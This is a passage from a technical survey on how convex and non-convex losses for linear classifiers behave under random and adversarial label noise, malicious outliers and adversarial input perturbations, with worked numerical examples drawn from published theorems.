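Long and Servedio's theorem uses real-valued features, and they tested experimentally whether binary features would avoid the problem. Each of 100 datasets had 4,000 examples and 21 features with values of +1 or −1, and an equal vote over all the features classified every clean example correctly. A quarter of the examples agreed with the label on all features, a quarter only on the first 11, and half on 5 of the first 11 and 6 of the last 10. With 10% label noise, the average training error after 100 rounds of boosting was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the log loss, and 27% for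 MadaBoost, whose loss grows linearly on misclassified examples. The slower-growing losses did somewhat better, but all three errors were far above the roughly 10% that a perfect classifier would have scored even if error was measured against the noisy labels.

### Why symmetric losses escape

Suppose that ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals the same constant K at every margin. The expected loss of an example under random flips is then

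(1 − η)ℓ(z) + η(K − ℓ(z)) = (1 − 2η)ℓ(z) + ηK.

Averaging over the data gives

noisy risk = (1 − 2η) · clean risk + ηK,

where the risk of a classifier is its average expected loss. Below a 50% flip rate, 1 − 2η is positive. The noise therefore shrinks the differences between classifiers but does not change their order, and the noisy and clean risks have the same minimisers. Van Rooyen and colleagues credit this condition to a 2013 paper by Manwani and Sastry, and Ghosh and colleagues rely on it too. For the ramp loss, K is 2.

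The result holds only if every example has the same flip rate η, so it does not cover an adversary who chooses which labels to flip. Flipping labels shrinks the risk but not a norm penalty, so training with a penalty λ on noisy labels is equivalent to training with a penalty λ/(1 − 2η) on clean ones. At a 10% flip rate, the penalty is effectively a quarter stronger. With a finite sample, flipping also shrinks the differences in risk between classifiers but not the sampling error, so training needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as much data for the same reliability, which is 1.6 times as much at a 10% flip rate and 2,500 times as much at 49%.

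A non-convex loss that isn't symmetric may fail like a convex one, even if it is bounded. Van Rooyen and colleagues tested two such losses on the four examples, with g = 1/60 and 30% of labels flipped. They used the TangentBoost loss, (2 arctan(z) − 1)², which never exceeds about 17.2, and the t-logistic loss, which grows only logarithmically for misclassified points. Searches over a fine grid and from 100 random starts found minimisers near (0.2, 1.3) and (1.0, 5.1), both of which misclassify the penalizers.

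### The unhinged loss

A convex loss can be symmetric only if it is a straight line. Rearranging the symmetry condition gives ℓ(z) = K − ℓ(−z), and the right-hand side is concave whenever ℓ is convex. Only a straight line is both convex and concave. Van Rooyen and colleagues therefore propose 1 − z, which is the hinge loss without the cutoff at zero, and call it the unhinged loss. Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to it because it keeps falling below zero as the margin grows, rather than approaching zero. Each extra unit of margin on the large-margin example therefore lowers the loss on a correct copy by as much as it raises the loss on a flipped copy.

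Since the loss has no minimum, training needs a limit or a penalty on ‖w‖. The solution is then a multiple of the average of y·x, so the classifier scores an input by its similarity to the positive examples minus its similarity to the negative ones. Random flips multiply the average by 1 − 2η but don't change its direction. For the four examples with g = 0.04, the direction is (1.12, 0.12), which classifies all of them correctly.

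Van Rooyen and colleagues then show that a strong norm penalty makes the usual convex losses behave like the unhinged loss. If no input is longer than R and λ is at least R², the SVM's weights are so small that no margin exceeds 1. No example then reaches the flat part of the hinge loss, so the solution is exactly the unhinged one. For other convex potentials with a second derivative, the direction of w approaches the unhinged direction as λ grows. The hinge loss can classify correctly with a much smaller λ. On the four examples with g = 0.04 and 10% flips, R² is 1, but by direct calculation any λ above 0.024 is enough to classify all four correctly.

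The experiments used 800 noisy training examples drawn from the four-example distribution, with almost no penalty, and were repeated 125 times. The hinge loss had an average error of 15% with 10% of labels flipped and 42% with 40% flipped. The unhinged loss had no errors with up to 40% flipped, but its average error was 34% at 49%, where the shortage of data described above becomes severe. The published value of g for this example, ½, is probably a misprint, because the hinge minimiser classifies all four examples correctly whenever g is above 1/6.

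The square loss passes the same robustness test, a result that Van Rooyen and colleagues also attribute to Manwani and Sastry. The square loss is not symmetric, but random flips multiply its best weights by 1 − 2η, so the boundary does not move. This robustness does not help on the four examples, because the best weights with clean labels, about (1.10, 2.66), already misclassify the penalizers.

| Loss, with g = 0.04 | Weights at 10% flips | Flip rates at which it misclassifies the penalizers |
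|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | (1, 4.8) | above 8.05% |
| Log loss | (2.75, 4.5) | above about 4.97% |
| Ramp loss, global minimum | (25, 0), among others | none below 50% |
| Unhinged loss, norm limited | a multiple of (1.12, 0.12) | none below 50% |
| Square loss | (0.88, 2.12) | all, including 0% |

### Robust but no better than guessing

Long and Servedio made the corresponding objection to the unhinged loss in their 2021 note. Robustness in van Rooyen and colleagues' sense means only that training on noisy labels does no worse than training on clean ones, and both can produce equally bad classifiers.

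Their example again has only positive labels. A quarter of the data lies at (1, 0), a quarter at (g, √(1 − g²)), close to the top of the unit circle, and half at (g, −2g). The weights (1, 0) separate all of it with margin g, but the second group pulls the average of y·x upwards. With g = 0.05, the average is about (0.29, 0.20). Used as weights, it gives the third group a negative score. For any g below 0.0901, the unhinged loss misclassifies half the data even without label noise.

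This also weakens the case for strong regularisation. On Long and Servedio's second dataset, an SVM with λ ≥ 1 has the unhinged solution, so it misclassifies half of the clean data, all of which an SVM with a very small penalty would classify correctly. Tuning λ does not solve the problem, because with g = 0.04 and 10% flips, a direct calculation for the hinge loss gives an error of one half on this dataset at every λ ≥ 0. A weak penalty leaves the weights near (1, 0.96) and a strong one leaves them in a direction near (1, 0.75), but classifying the third group correctly requires w₁ to be more than twice w₂. The ramp loss still has a correct global minimum, by the symmetry argument.

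Long and Servedio argue that robustness to noise alone is not evidence of accuracy. They do not claim that the unhinged loss is bad in practice. They cite work in which it reached reasonable accuracy on natural data, and note that it is closely related to naive Bayes, a simple classifier that often does well.

### Blaming the linear model

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) argue in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* that the failure comes from the class of linear classifiers, not from the losses or the boosting algorithms. After 10% flips, each of the four inputs has label +1 with probability 0.9, so the log loss for each is lowest at a score of ln 9, about 2.2. A model that could give all four inputs this score would classify them all correctly. A linear classifier without an offset cannot give them all this score, because a score of 2.2 at (1,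 0) fixes w₁ and leaves only w₂ to set the scores of the puller and the penalizers.

Decision trees do not have this difficulty. A tree splits the inputs into groups, called leaves, and makes a separate prediction in each. If a share p of the clean labels in a leaf is positive, random flips change the share to η + (1 − 2η)p, which is on the same side of one half, so with unlimited data no leaf changes its prediction. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022 preprint) presents a boosting algorithm that can train linear classifiers, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers with the same losses. On the four-example data, the trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers recovered the best possible predictions under all four losses tested, while the linear classifiers fell to 50% accuracy once g was small enough. Using an asymmetric loss, which treats errors on the two classes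 differently, did not prevent this.

The tree reaches the right answer on this dataset in one step only because a single leaf predicts +1 everywhere, which a linear classifier with an offset could also do. The mirrored version with eight examples would be a fairer comparison. There, a tree needs one split, at x₁ = 0, and a linear classifier trained with the hinge or log loss still fails.

Van Rooyen and colleagues had already established the general point that, with no restriction on the model, random flips do not harm any loss whose minimiser is also the most accurate classifier. They added that richer models need more data. Long and Servedio's 2010 paper named boosting methods outside their framework that tolerate random flips by building branching programs, which resemble trees. The preprint is more cautious than the published abstract, warning that blaming the model alone would be as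 one-sided as blaming the loss. Once someone has chosen a linear classifier, the loss still determines whether it classifies the penalizers correctly.

### From constructed to ordinary data

For any given convex potential and flip rate, Long and Servedio construct a dataset on which that loss fails at that rate. This rules out any guarantee that a convex potential will tolerate some fixed rate of random flips on every dataset with a positive margin, however small. As they note, it doesn't rule out guarantees in which the tolerated rate depends on the margin. The hinge calculation is consistent with such a guarantee, since the threshold on the four examples is about 2.4g when g is small. Guarantees for particular kinds of data also remain possible, and the theorems in the next section assume margin and density conditions that exclude datasets like this one.

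A counterexample does not show how often ordinary data have the same structure. In the four-example dataset, half the data lie very near the boundary, a quarter lie 25 times as far from it, and fitting the puller turns the classifier toward a direction that misclassifies the half near the boundary. Van Rooyen and colleagues also flipped labels in standard public datasets, with a threshold tuned on the training set. On the four datasets in their main results, flipping 10% of the labels raised the hinge loss's error by about 1 percentage point on two and by 10 on the other two, which is a real loss of accuracy but far from a collapse to 50%.

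The unhinged loss was usually more robust in the same comparison. With 40% of the labels flipped in the iris data, its error was 13%, compared with 35% for the hinge loss. On another dataset, the hinge loss did better with clean labels and with 10% flipped, but slightly worse with 20% flipped. Its error rose from 5% to 15% to 21%, while the unhinged loss stayed at 19%.

### Convex losses under Gaussian inputs

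Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues (2020) prove in *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* that convex losses can fail even when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. An adversary can choose which labels to flip so that minimising any convex loss that decreases with the margin gives an error of at least order opt·√log(1/opt), where opt is the lowest error that any linear classifier without an offset achieves on the corrupted distribution. The same choice of flips works against every such loss, and the ratio of this bound to opt grows without limit as opt goes to zero. With a non-convex loss, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using a few examples at a time, reaches an error of order opt plus a small ε.

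The loss that works is a smoothed version of the 0-1 loss. If d is an example's signed distance from the boundary, positive on the correct side, the loss is

1 / (1 + exp(d/σ)),

where σ sets the width of the transition from 1 to 0. Its values at d and −d always add up to 1, so it is symmetric. But the symmetry argument does not apply here, because the flip rate varies from input to input. Diakonikolas and colleagues need a different proof.

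For the negative result, the adversary flips labels only on inputs farther than some radius Z from the origin, and leaves one sector unflipped so that the wrong labels turn w to one side. In a Gaussian distribution, a share opt of the inputs lies beyond a radius of order √log(1/opt). Each flipped input contributes to the gradient in proportion to its length, and a convex loss cannot flatten out on badly misclassified examples, so the flipped inputs together contribute an amount of order opt·√log(1/opt). When w is at a small angle θ to the true direction, the clean inputs contribute at most an amount proportional to θ in the opposite direction. The two contributions can therefore cancel only if θ is at least of order opt·√log(1/opt), and w then disagrees with the true classifier on a share θ/π of the inputs.

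The positive result depends on the smoothed loss being almost flat except in a band of width about σ around the current boundary. Flipped labels far from the boundary therefore have almost no effect. The adversary can put the flips inside the band, but their number is limited. If σ is a sufficiently large multiple of opt, the clean inputs in the band outweigh the flipped ones whenever w is far from the true direction. The gradient then cannot vanish, and SGD cannot settle at a bad local minimum, except near the exact opposite of the true direction. If σ is too small, the flipped labels can fill the band. Since opt is unknown, the algorithm tries a range of values for σ and keeps the candidate with the fewest errors on fresh examples, which also eliminates the reversed classifiers.

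Heavier tails make the comparison worse for convex losses, because more of the flipped inputs can be very long. If the density of the inputs falls only as a power of their length, the lower bound becomes opt^(1 − 1/s) times an unknown constant, where a smaller s means heavier tails. For s = 3 and opt = 1%, opt^(1 − 1/s) is 4.6%.

For Gaussian inputs the gap grows slowly. Reducing the flipped share from 1% to one in a million multiplies √log(1/opt) by only 1.7. The proofs also have unfavourable constants. With 1% of the inputs beyond the radius Z, the lower-bound proof guarantees that the trained boundary is off by at least about 0.06 degrees, which affects 0.04% of inputs. The proof for the smoothed loss requires opt to be more than 30,000 times smaller than σ. The two theorems establish how the errors scale as the share of flipped labels goes to zero, but a practitioner cannot use them to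 choose a loss when 1% of the labels are wrong.

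## Proofs that margin-based training survives flipped labels, and where they stop

Long and Servedio's counterexamples do not rule out guarantees for data with more structure, and Talwar proves one. The guarantee holds for ordinary hinge-loss training even when an adversary chooses which labels to flip. It also bounds the error on clean examples, which can be far below the share of flipped labels.

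### Talwar's conditions

Talwar divides the n training examples into inliers and outliers. Some weights w* classify every inlier correctly with geometric margin γ*. The outliers, a share η of the examples, can be anything. Training minimises the total loss subject to ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ, where γ is at most γ*. This limit is loose enough to allow w* to be scaled so that every inlier has a score margin of at least 1.

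The loss must meet the conditions mentioned earlier: it never increases with the score margin, its slope is never steeper than −L for some number L, its slope is −1 or steeper at every margin up to ½, and it is flat from margin 1 onwards. For the hinge loss, L = 1. The loss need not be convex. If it isn't, the result holds at any point that satisfies the gradient condition for a minimum.

Talwar calls the condition on the data *dense pancakes*. For a unit vector v, the pancake of an example is the set of inliers whose value of y(v·x) lies within τ of the example's own. In many dimensions this set is a thin, very wide slab, hence the name. A pancake is ρ-dense if it holds at least a fraction ρ of the inliers. The data satisfy the condition if, for every direction v, all but a fraction β of clean examples have a ρ-dense pancake.

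The result depends on the outliers only through their *sum norm*. This is the length of the longest vector you can get by adding up y·x over a subset of them. For a thousand outliers whose vectors y·x have length 1, the sum norm is 1,000 if the vectors all point the same way but only about 32 if they are mutually perpendicular.

Talwar's central lemma says that the trained classifier gets a clean example right if its pancake is ρ-dense with τ ≤ γ/2 and

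(1 − η) · ρ · n · √(γ*² − τ²) > L · (sum norm of the outliers).

The left side is the number of inliers in the pancake times a distance that is at least 0.87γ*.

### Why the outliers cannot hold the balance

Suppose the trained w misclassifies a clean example. Then y(v·x) is zero or negative for that example in the direction v = w/‖w‖, so it is at most τ ≤ γ/2 for everything in the example's pancake. Since ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ, every example in the pancake has a score margin of at most ½, where the loss has a slope of −1 or steeper. If the misclassified example is in a dense region, many examples therefore contribute to the gradient with respect to w.

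If training ended at a w strictly inside the norm limit, the gradients of all the examples would sum to zero. Each inlier in the pancake pulls towards w* with a strength of at least γ*, and the other inliers pull the same way or not at all. Only the outliers can pull away from w*, with a total strength of at most L times their sum norm. By the lemma's inequality, this is less than the inliers' total pull, so the gradients cannot sum to zero and w cannot be the minimum.

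If training ended at the limit, the total gradient need not be zero, but it must be parallel to w. Talwar therefore measures the pull along the part of w* that is perpendicular to w. The crowd still pulls the right way, each member with a strength of at least √(γ*² − τ²), but some of the other inliers might now pull the wrong way. Talwar shows that this can happen only to inliers with a score margin above 1, and there the flat part of the loss silences them. (His argument takes the angle between w and w* to be acute. If it is obtuse, the argument for the interior works again, because the norm limit pushes w inwards, which is then also towards w*.)

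The log loss fails at this step because an inlier with a score margin of 3 still contributes a small gradient. A referee of Talwar's paper called the flatness condition essential and objected that it excludes the log loss. The referee is right when training ends at the norm limit, but the argument for solutions strictly inside the limit never uses flatness, so it also covers the ordinary log loss, suitably rescaled. If the minimiser is finite, one can always loosen the limit until training ends inside it, but this makes γ smaller, so the pancakes are thinner and contain fewer inliers.

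Truncating the log loss at margin 1 and multiplying it by 2.65, as described earlier, removes this difficulty. But L is then 2.65, so the lemma's limit on the outliers' sum norm is only 1/2.65 of its limit under the hinge loss. This limit depends on the ratio between the loss's steepest slope and its slope at margin ½.

### The lemma on the four examples

Long and Servedio's four-example dataset gives the lemma a fair test, because the true failure points are known. With g = 0.04, the geometric margin is 0.04 and the norm limit is 25. The two penalizers are half of the inliers and lie at the same point, so ρ = ½ and τ can be zero. If a share η of labels flips at random, the flipped examples have a sum norm of 0.2816ηn. The inequality becomes

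0.02(1 − η) > 0.2816ηL,

which protects the penalizers up to 6.6% flips under the hinge loss and 2.6% under the truncated, rescaled log loss. An adversary does better by flipping only copies of the large-margin example, which all point the same way. Direct minimisation gives the actual thresholds.

| Share of all labels flipped | Lemma protects up to | Training fails above |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, random flips | 6.6% | 8.05% |
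| Truncated log loss, random flips | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Hinge loss, flips on the large-margin example | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Truncated log loss, flips on the large-margin example | 0.75% | 1.2% |

The lemma is conservative by less than a factor of two throughout, which is unusually tight for a theorem of this kind. It also ranks the two losses correctly here. Truncating the log loss does not help on this dataset; the ordinary log loss tolerates slightly more random flips, about 4.97%.

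### From the lemma to tolerated noise rates

In general, the amount of noise the lemma allows depends on how closely the adversary can align the outliers. Under malicious noise, the adversary can put every outlier at the same point on the edge of the unit ball, so their sum has norm ηn. The lemma then allows a fraction of outliers of order γρ, the margin times the density.

An adversary who can only flip labels has to take the inputs as they are. Talwar assumes that the inputs come from a few log-concave clusters, meaning that the logarithm of each cluster's density is a concave function, as for a Gaussian. With d features, the spread of each cluster in any direction is at most about 1/√d. Vectors like these rarely line up. Even if the adversary picks the worst m of them, the sum norm is at most a constant times

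√m + mμ + m·log(2n/m)/√d,

where μ bounds the length of the cluster means. When γ and μ are both of order 1/√d, the two sides of the lemma's inequality shrink at the same rate as d grows, and the tolerated share of flips stays constant. This requires a margin of at least C·log(1/β)/√d. The tolerated share is also at most of order γ/μ, so clusters whose centres lie far from the origin compared with the margin lose the constant rate. For random flips the result is slightly better, because the adversary cannot select the examples and the logarithm drops out.

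To see what the constant C means in practice, take 10,000 features and two Gaussian clouds, one per class, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in every direction and centres 0.2 from the boundary on either side. By Talwar's density theorems, about 430,000 clean examples are enough for pancakes with τ = 0.071 to hold 49% of the inliers, for all but 2% of examples. The margin must then be at least 0.141. With these values, the lemma gives a tolerance of about 5.7% for arbitrary outliers inside the unit ball. For adversarial flips the tolerance is about 17%, counting every flipped example as lost to the pancake. These rates are respectable, but they require a margin 14 standard deviations wide. With only 100 features and a standard deviation of 0.1, the same theorems would require a margin above 1.2, which is longer than any input Talwar allows.

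### What margins alone can buy

Without the density condition, a learner can tolerate much less noise. Suppose that a share ε of the clean data lies at a single input. An adversary who controls a share ε/(1 + ε) of the examples can make that input appear equally often with the right and wrong labels, so no learner can tell which is correct. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* concludes that, without assumptions on the data, a learner that aims for error ε can tolerate malicious noise only at rates below ε/(1 + ε).

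Convex losses fall well short of even that ceiling. In *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* (2011), Long and Servedio prove that for any margin γ and target error ε up to 1/8, there is a dataset on which minimising a convex loss almost surely misses the target under malicious noise at a rate of 16εγ. ("Halfspace" here means a linear classifier.) In this result they fix the margin first, whereas in their 2010 result they chose it to suit the noise rate.

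The main construction needs only two clean inputs, both labeled positive. A share 2ε of the clean data lies at about (γ, 0) and the rest at (0, 1). The adversary adds negative examples, half at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1). Only the sign of w₁ decides whether the classifier gets the small group right. At w₁ = 0, the small group and the outliers at (1, 0) all have margin zero, so the sign depends on which group has the larger product of number and distance from the origin, as with the ten examples on a line. If γ = 0.1 and the small group is 10% of the data, the outliers have the larger product once η exceeds about 2%, and the classifier then gets the whole small group wrong. As before, a norm penalty doesn't help.

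This fits Talwar's lemma closely. The small group's pancake may hold only 10% of the inliers, in which case the lemma guarantees that the group is classified correctly up to 1.4% noise. The actual threshold is about 2%. Talwar's better rate depends entirely on ruling out small, isolated groups.

Among convex losses, the hinge loss is close to the best possible in this worst case. In *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) prove that the minimiser of the hinge loss has an error of at most (1/γ + 1)ν, where ν is the share of the corrupted data that the best classifier with ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ fails to give a score margin of 1. The best classifier's hinge loss is at most 1/γ + 1 on each example it fails and zero on the rest, so its average loss is at most (1/γ + 1)ν. The hinge minimiser's average loss is no higher, and its error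 is at most its average loss because the hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss. For γ = 0.1 and ν = 0.1%, the bound is 1.1%. They also show that for every convex loss there are data on which the minimiser's error is at least half the hinge bound, or at least one half if that is smaller.

For the log loss, Ben-David and colleagues prove a lower bound also proportional to 1/γ and conclude that it behaves much like the hinge loss when margins are small, but they give no matching upper bound. Applying their short argument to the log loss adds a logarithmic factor, because the best classifier's loss on its good examples never reaches zero. In the same numerical case, the bound is about 8% instead of 1.1%, although the true worst case may be lower. The squared hinge loss is provably worse, with an error that can grow as 1/γ². With the published constants, however, its lower bound exceeds the hinge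 loss's upper bound only for margins below about 0.0076.

Long and Servedio also give an algorithm that tolerates more noise than the convex limit allows. It boosts majority votes of random linear classifiers and tolerates noise of order εγ√log(1/γ). The gain is small, roughly a factor of two at γ = 0.01 if constants are ignored, and the algorithm outputs a combination of linear classifiers rather than a single one.

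### Reweighting the hinge loss

Talwar's tolerance for arbitrary outliers stops at order γ because the adversary can line them all up. But a pile of examples in one direction is conspicuous. Shen (2025), in *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, exploits this by choosing a weight for each example before training. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Discard inputs of extreme length.
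2. Find weights qᵢ between 0 and 1 that add up to at least (1 − ξ)n and satisfy (1/n) Σ qᵢ(v·xᵢ)² ≤ σ̄² for every unit vector v.
3. Minimise the hinge loss with each example's loss multiplied by qᵢ, subject to ‖w‖ ≤ 1/γ.

Here ξ is an upper bound on the share of corrupted examples, and the cap σ̄² is 2(1/d + r²), where r bounds the length of the cluster means. With high probability, weights of 1 for clean examples and 0 for corrupted ones satisfy step 2, so a solution exists. The algorithm doesn't have to identify the clean examples, because any weights that meet the constraints will do. It can find such weights in polynomial time by solving a linear program that doesn't use the labels.

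Suppose r = 0.1 and d is very large, so the cap is about 0.02. If 5% of the examples lie at one point at distance 1 from the origin, they alone raise the mean square in that direction to 0.05, so their average weight must fall to 0.4 or less. Moving them further out lowers their influence. The adversary does best by placing them at distance 0.63, where they just fit under the cap at full weight and their sum has norm 0.032n. In general, the norm of the outliers' weighted sum is at most σ̄√ξ·n. Since σ̄ and γ are both of order 1/√d in Shen's setting, the outliers' pull and the clean examples' pull again shrink together as d grows. Clean neighbours keep most of their weight, because step 2 can remove at most ξn in total.

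The weights do not protect against flipped labels on ordinary inputs, because those inputs do not stand out. The proof does not need that protection, because such examples do not align with one another.

Shen's reweighting theorem is the first to give an efficient algorithm a constant tolerance for malicious noise, but the constant is 2⁻³², about one corrupted example in 4.3 billion. (The last step of the proof seems to allow 2⁻²⁸.) With 10,000 features, a target error of 5% and a failure probability of 5%, the stated sample size exceeds 10¹⁴. Shen says he made little effort to optimise the constants, but also that this approach cannot reach rates near one half. For the Gaussian clouds above, Talwar's lemma for the plain hinge loss gives a far larger tolerance, 5.7%. Shen's theorem establishes how the tolerance scales as the margin shrinks, but it gives no reason yet to expect a reweighted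 SVM to beat a plain one on a particular dataset.

*Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Zeng and Shen, 2026) adapts the method to problems in which only s of the d features matter. It adds the limit |w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ √s, which favours weights that are mostly zero. The number of examples needed then grows as s²·log⁵d, compared with d·log⁴d for Shen's algorithm. If ten of a million features matter and the constants are comparable, that is roughly 700 times fewer examples.

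The extra limit complicates both halves of the method. Finding the sparse direction with the largest variance is NP-hard, so Zeng and Shen relax step 2 to a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices. They also redo Talwar's balance argument, since either of two limits can now constrain w. The tolerated rate is 2⁻²⁸, which they say careful accounting could raise to 2⁻⁹/k² for k clusters, or about 0.2% for one cluster. If the adversary can only flip labels, a simpler version of the algorithm also tolerates a constant rate.

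### The log loss without a margin

The log loss seems to have no counterpart to Talwar's or Shen's theorem. The closest results don't assume a margin, and they compare the classifier's error on the corrupted distribution with opt, the lowest error any linear classifier achieves there. In *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) construct a distribution with a well-behaved density on which the log-loss minimiser has an error of order √opt. If opt is 1%, for example, that error is 10%, up to a constant factor. If the density also meets a smoothness condition and training limits ‖w‖, the error is of order opt, apart from logarithmic factors.

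Ji and colleagues can drop the smoothness condition by adding one more convex optimisation step, which uses the hinge loss. So the hinge loss has an advantage here too, though it serves as a correction to a log-loss solution.

More recent work mostly changes the algorithm. *Quantile-based Loss Filtering for Outlier-Robust Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) keeps the log loss with a norm penalty but filters examples during training according to how their losses rank. Its logistic-regression test uses separable two-dimensional data with randomly flipped labels, and it gives no margin guarantee like Talwar's. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) achieves an error within a constant factor of opt for all full-dimensional log-concave input distributions, and allows an offset. Its algorithm uses robust estimates of means and covariances instead of minimising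 one loss over the whole training set.

### Where the guarantees stop

Talwar's guarantee for the hinge loss can lapse in several ways:

- **The margin is too small.** Pancakes can be at most half as thick on each side as the margin. In the Gaussian example, a margin of one standard deviation leaves 38% of the inliers in a pancake through the middle of the cloud, but only 0.6% in one that is three standard deviations out.
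- **Some examples are isolated.** A group that makes up 1% of the data, with a margin of 0.1 and no neighbours, has protection only up to about 0.1% arbitrary outliers. The overall error bound can still look good, because β sets such examples aside.
- **The adversary places the inputs.** The tolerance then falls to order γρ, and only if something limits their length. Outliers ten times as long cut the 5.7% in the Gaussian example to about 0.6%.
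- **The loss never goes flat.** Correctly classified inliers can then help the outliers once w reaches the norm limit.
- **The norm limit is missing or badly set.** If ‖w‖ is too large, the neighbours of a misclassified example can have margins above 1 and stop pulling. If the limit is below 1/γ*, inliers on the right side may never reach the flat part, and the hinge loss starts to behave like the unhinged loss.
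- **There are fewer examples than features.** The sampling theorem needs a number of examples proportional to d, which excludes most kernel SVMs. Talwar suggests first projecting the data at random onto about 1/γ² dimensions, but leaves the ordinary kernel SVM open.

A practitioner can check the conditions on the loss and the norm directly, but the conditions on the data are harder to check. An SVM trained with a penalty also minimises the hinge loss under a limit equal to its own ‖w‖, so that value can be used for 1/γ. Talwar notes that the proof needs dense pancakes only in the direction of the trained w, which one could test on a clean validation set by counting each example's neighbours. Another of Talwar's referees asked how anyone would know which validation examples are inliers, and there is no good way to tell without hand-checked labels. The margin γ* is also hard to check, because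 it depends on the inliers and on an unknown w*. A third referee doubted that real data are separable with a margin. Talwar's theorem can allow a small share of violations by counting them as outliers, but this leaves a smaller budget for the adversary.

The sum norm is easier to bound when the adversary can only flip labels, because the inputs are then trustworthy. Shen's inequality, with every weight set to 1, bounds it by n√(ηs), where s is the largest mean square of the inputs along any direction. A standard eigenvalue routine computes s from the inputs alone. In the Gaussian example, this cruder bound guarantees protection against 6.8% adversarial flips, compared with about 17% from the finer estimate.

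## Derivations for perturbed inputs: dual norms, regularisation and margins

For a linear classifier, the most harmful perturbation an attacker can make to a test input has an exact formula, which depends on the trained weights but not on the loss used to train them.

### The worst perturbation

Adding a perturbation δ to an input x changes its score margin from z to z + y(w·δ). The attacker wants the second term to be as negative as possible while keeping the size of δ at or below e. The dual norm of w, written D(w) here, is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size at most 1. Since δ and −δ have the same size, the attacker can lower the margin by just as much as they could raise it, and the worst case is

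z − e·D(w).

The dual norm depends on how the limit measures size:

| What the attacker's limit restricts | D(w) | D(w) for w = (3, 4) | Smallest e that brings a score of 2 to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of δ | Euclidean length of w | 5 | 0.40 |
| Largest change to any one coordinate | sum of the absolute weights | 7 | 0.29 |
| Sum of the absolute changes | largest absolute weight | 4 | 0.50 |

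Suppose w = (3, 4) and a positive example has a score of 2. With a Euclidean limit of 0.5, the attacker's best perturbation is (−0.3, −0.4), which lowers the score by 2.5 and flips the prediction. With a limit of 0.25 per coordinate, the best perturbation is (−0.25, −0.25), which lowers the score by 1.75 and doesn't change the prediction.

The robust error is the share of test inputs with z ≤ e·D(w). Two classifiers with the same w and b therefore have the same robust error, even if one was trained with the hinge loss and the other with the log loss.

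Small changes to every coordinate add up when there are many features. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian with 10,000 features and the classifier makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. If all its weights have the same size, D(w) for a per-coordinate limit is 100 times the Euclidean length of w, and changes of 0.01 per coordinate can flip 68% of predictions. If only one weight is nonzero, the same changes can flip 0.8% of them. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) studies training against such changes with Gaussian inputs, as the numbers of examples and features grow in a fixed ratio. In that limit, three summary statistics of the trained weights determine the robust error.

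### Worst-case losses and norm penalties

To train against this attacker, replace each score margin with the lowered one:

- worst-case hinge loss: max(0, 1 − z + e·D(w))
- worst-case log loss: log(1 + exp(−z + e·D(w)))

*Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) proves the Euclidean version for any loss that decreases with the margin. It also shows that a convex loss stays convex after the replacement.

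The attack sometimes adds less than e·D(w) to an example's loss, even though this term looks like a norm penalty. The table shows how much the attack adds when e·D(w) = 0.5.

| Increase in loss | z = −10 | z = 0 | z = 1.2 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Ramp loss | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Norm penalty of e·D(w) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

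With the hinge loss, the attack can raise an example's loss by the full penalty, e·D(w), only if the example's margin is at most 1. If every example is in that range, as in a very strongly penalised SVM, worst-case training is the same as adding e·D(w) to the average loss. Otherwise the penalty is larger than the average increase the attack can cause, and it still discourages large weights even when every example is too far from the boundary for the attack to raise its loss.

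The exponential loss gives a different equivalence, because lowering every margin by e·D(w) multiplies the loss by exp(e·D(w)). Worst-case training therefore minimises e·D(w) plus the logarithm of the clean loss. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) shows that the outcome depends on how e compares with the largest margin any w achieves on the training set, measured in the attacker's norm. If e is larger, there is a unique finite minimiser, which also minimises the clean loss plus λ·D(w) for some positive λ. Setting the gradients equal shows that λ is e times the average clean loss at the minimiser. If e is smaller, the weights grow without limit, whereas any positive λ would keep them finite.

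### Norm penalties and a shared budget

For the hinge loss, there is an attacker whose effect is exactly a norm penalty, but it isn't the test-time attacker. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, let the attacker move the training inputs, with one budget c for the whole set, so that the sizes of all the perturbations sum to at most c. If no linear classifier separates the training data, then for every w and b

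worst total hinge loss = total hinge loss + c·D(w).

The proof starts from the fact that moving one input by a distance r raises its hinge loss by at most r·D(w), so the attacker can add at most c·D(w) in total. The attacker can reach this bound because the data are not separable, which means every w and b misclassify at least one example. The hinge loss has slope −1 there, so using the whole budget on that example adds exactly c·D(w).

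The equivalence needs both conditions. If all the margins are above 1, the attacker must use part of the budget before any loss appears, and the penalty is only an upper bound on the increase in loss. If each input has its own budget, the attacker cannot concentrate the total perturbation on one example. With 1,000 examples and a shared budget of 1, the attacker may move one input by 1 or every input by 0.001. A test-time attacker has a separate budget for each input, so the equivalence doesn't describe evasion. Xu and colleagues choose the shared budget partly because allowing every input to move by c would multiply the total perturbation by the number of examples, which they consider too conservative.

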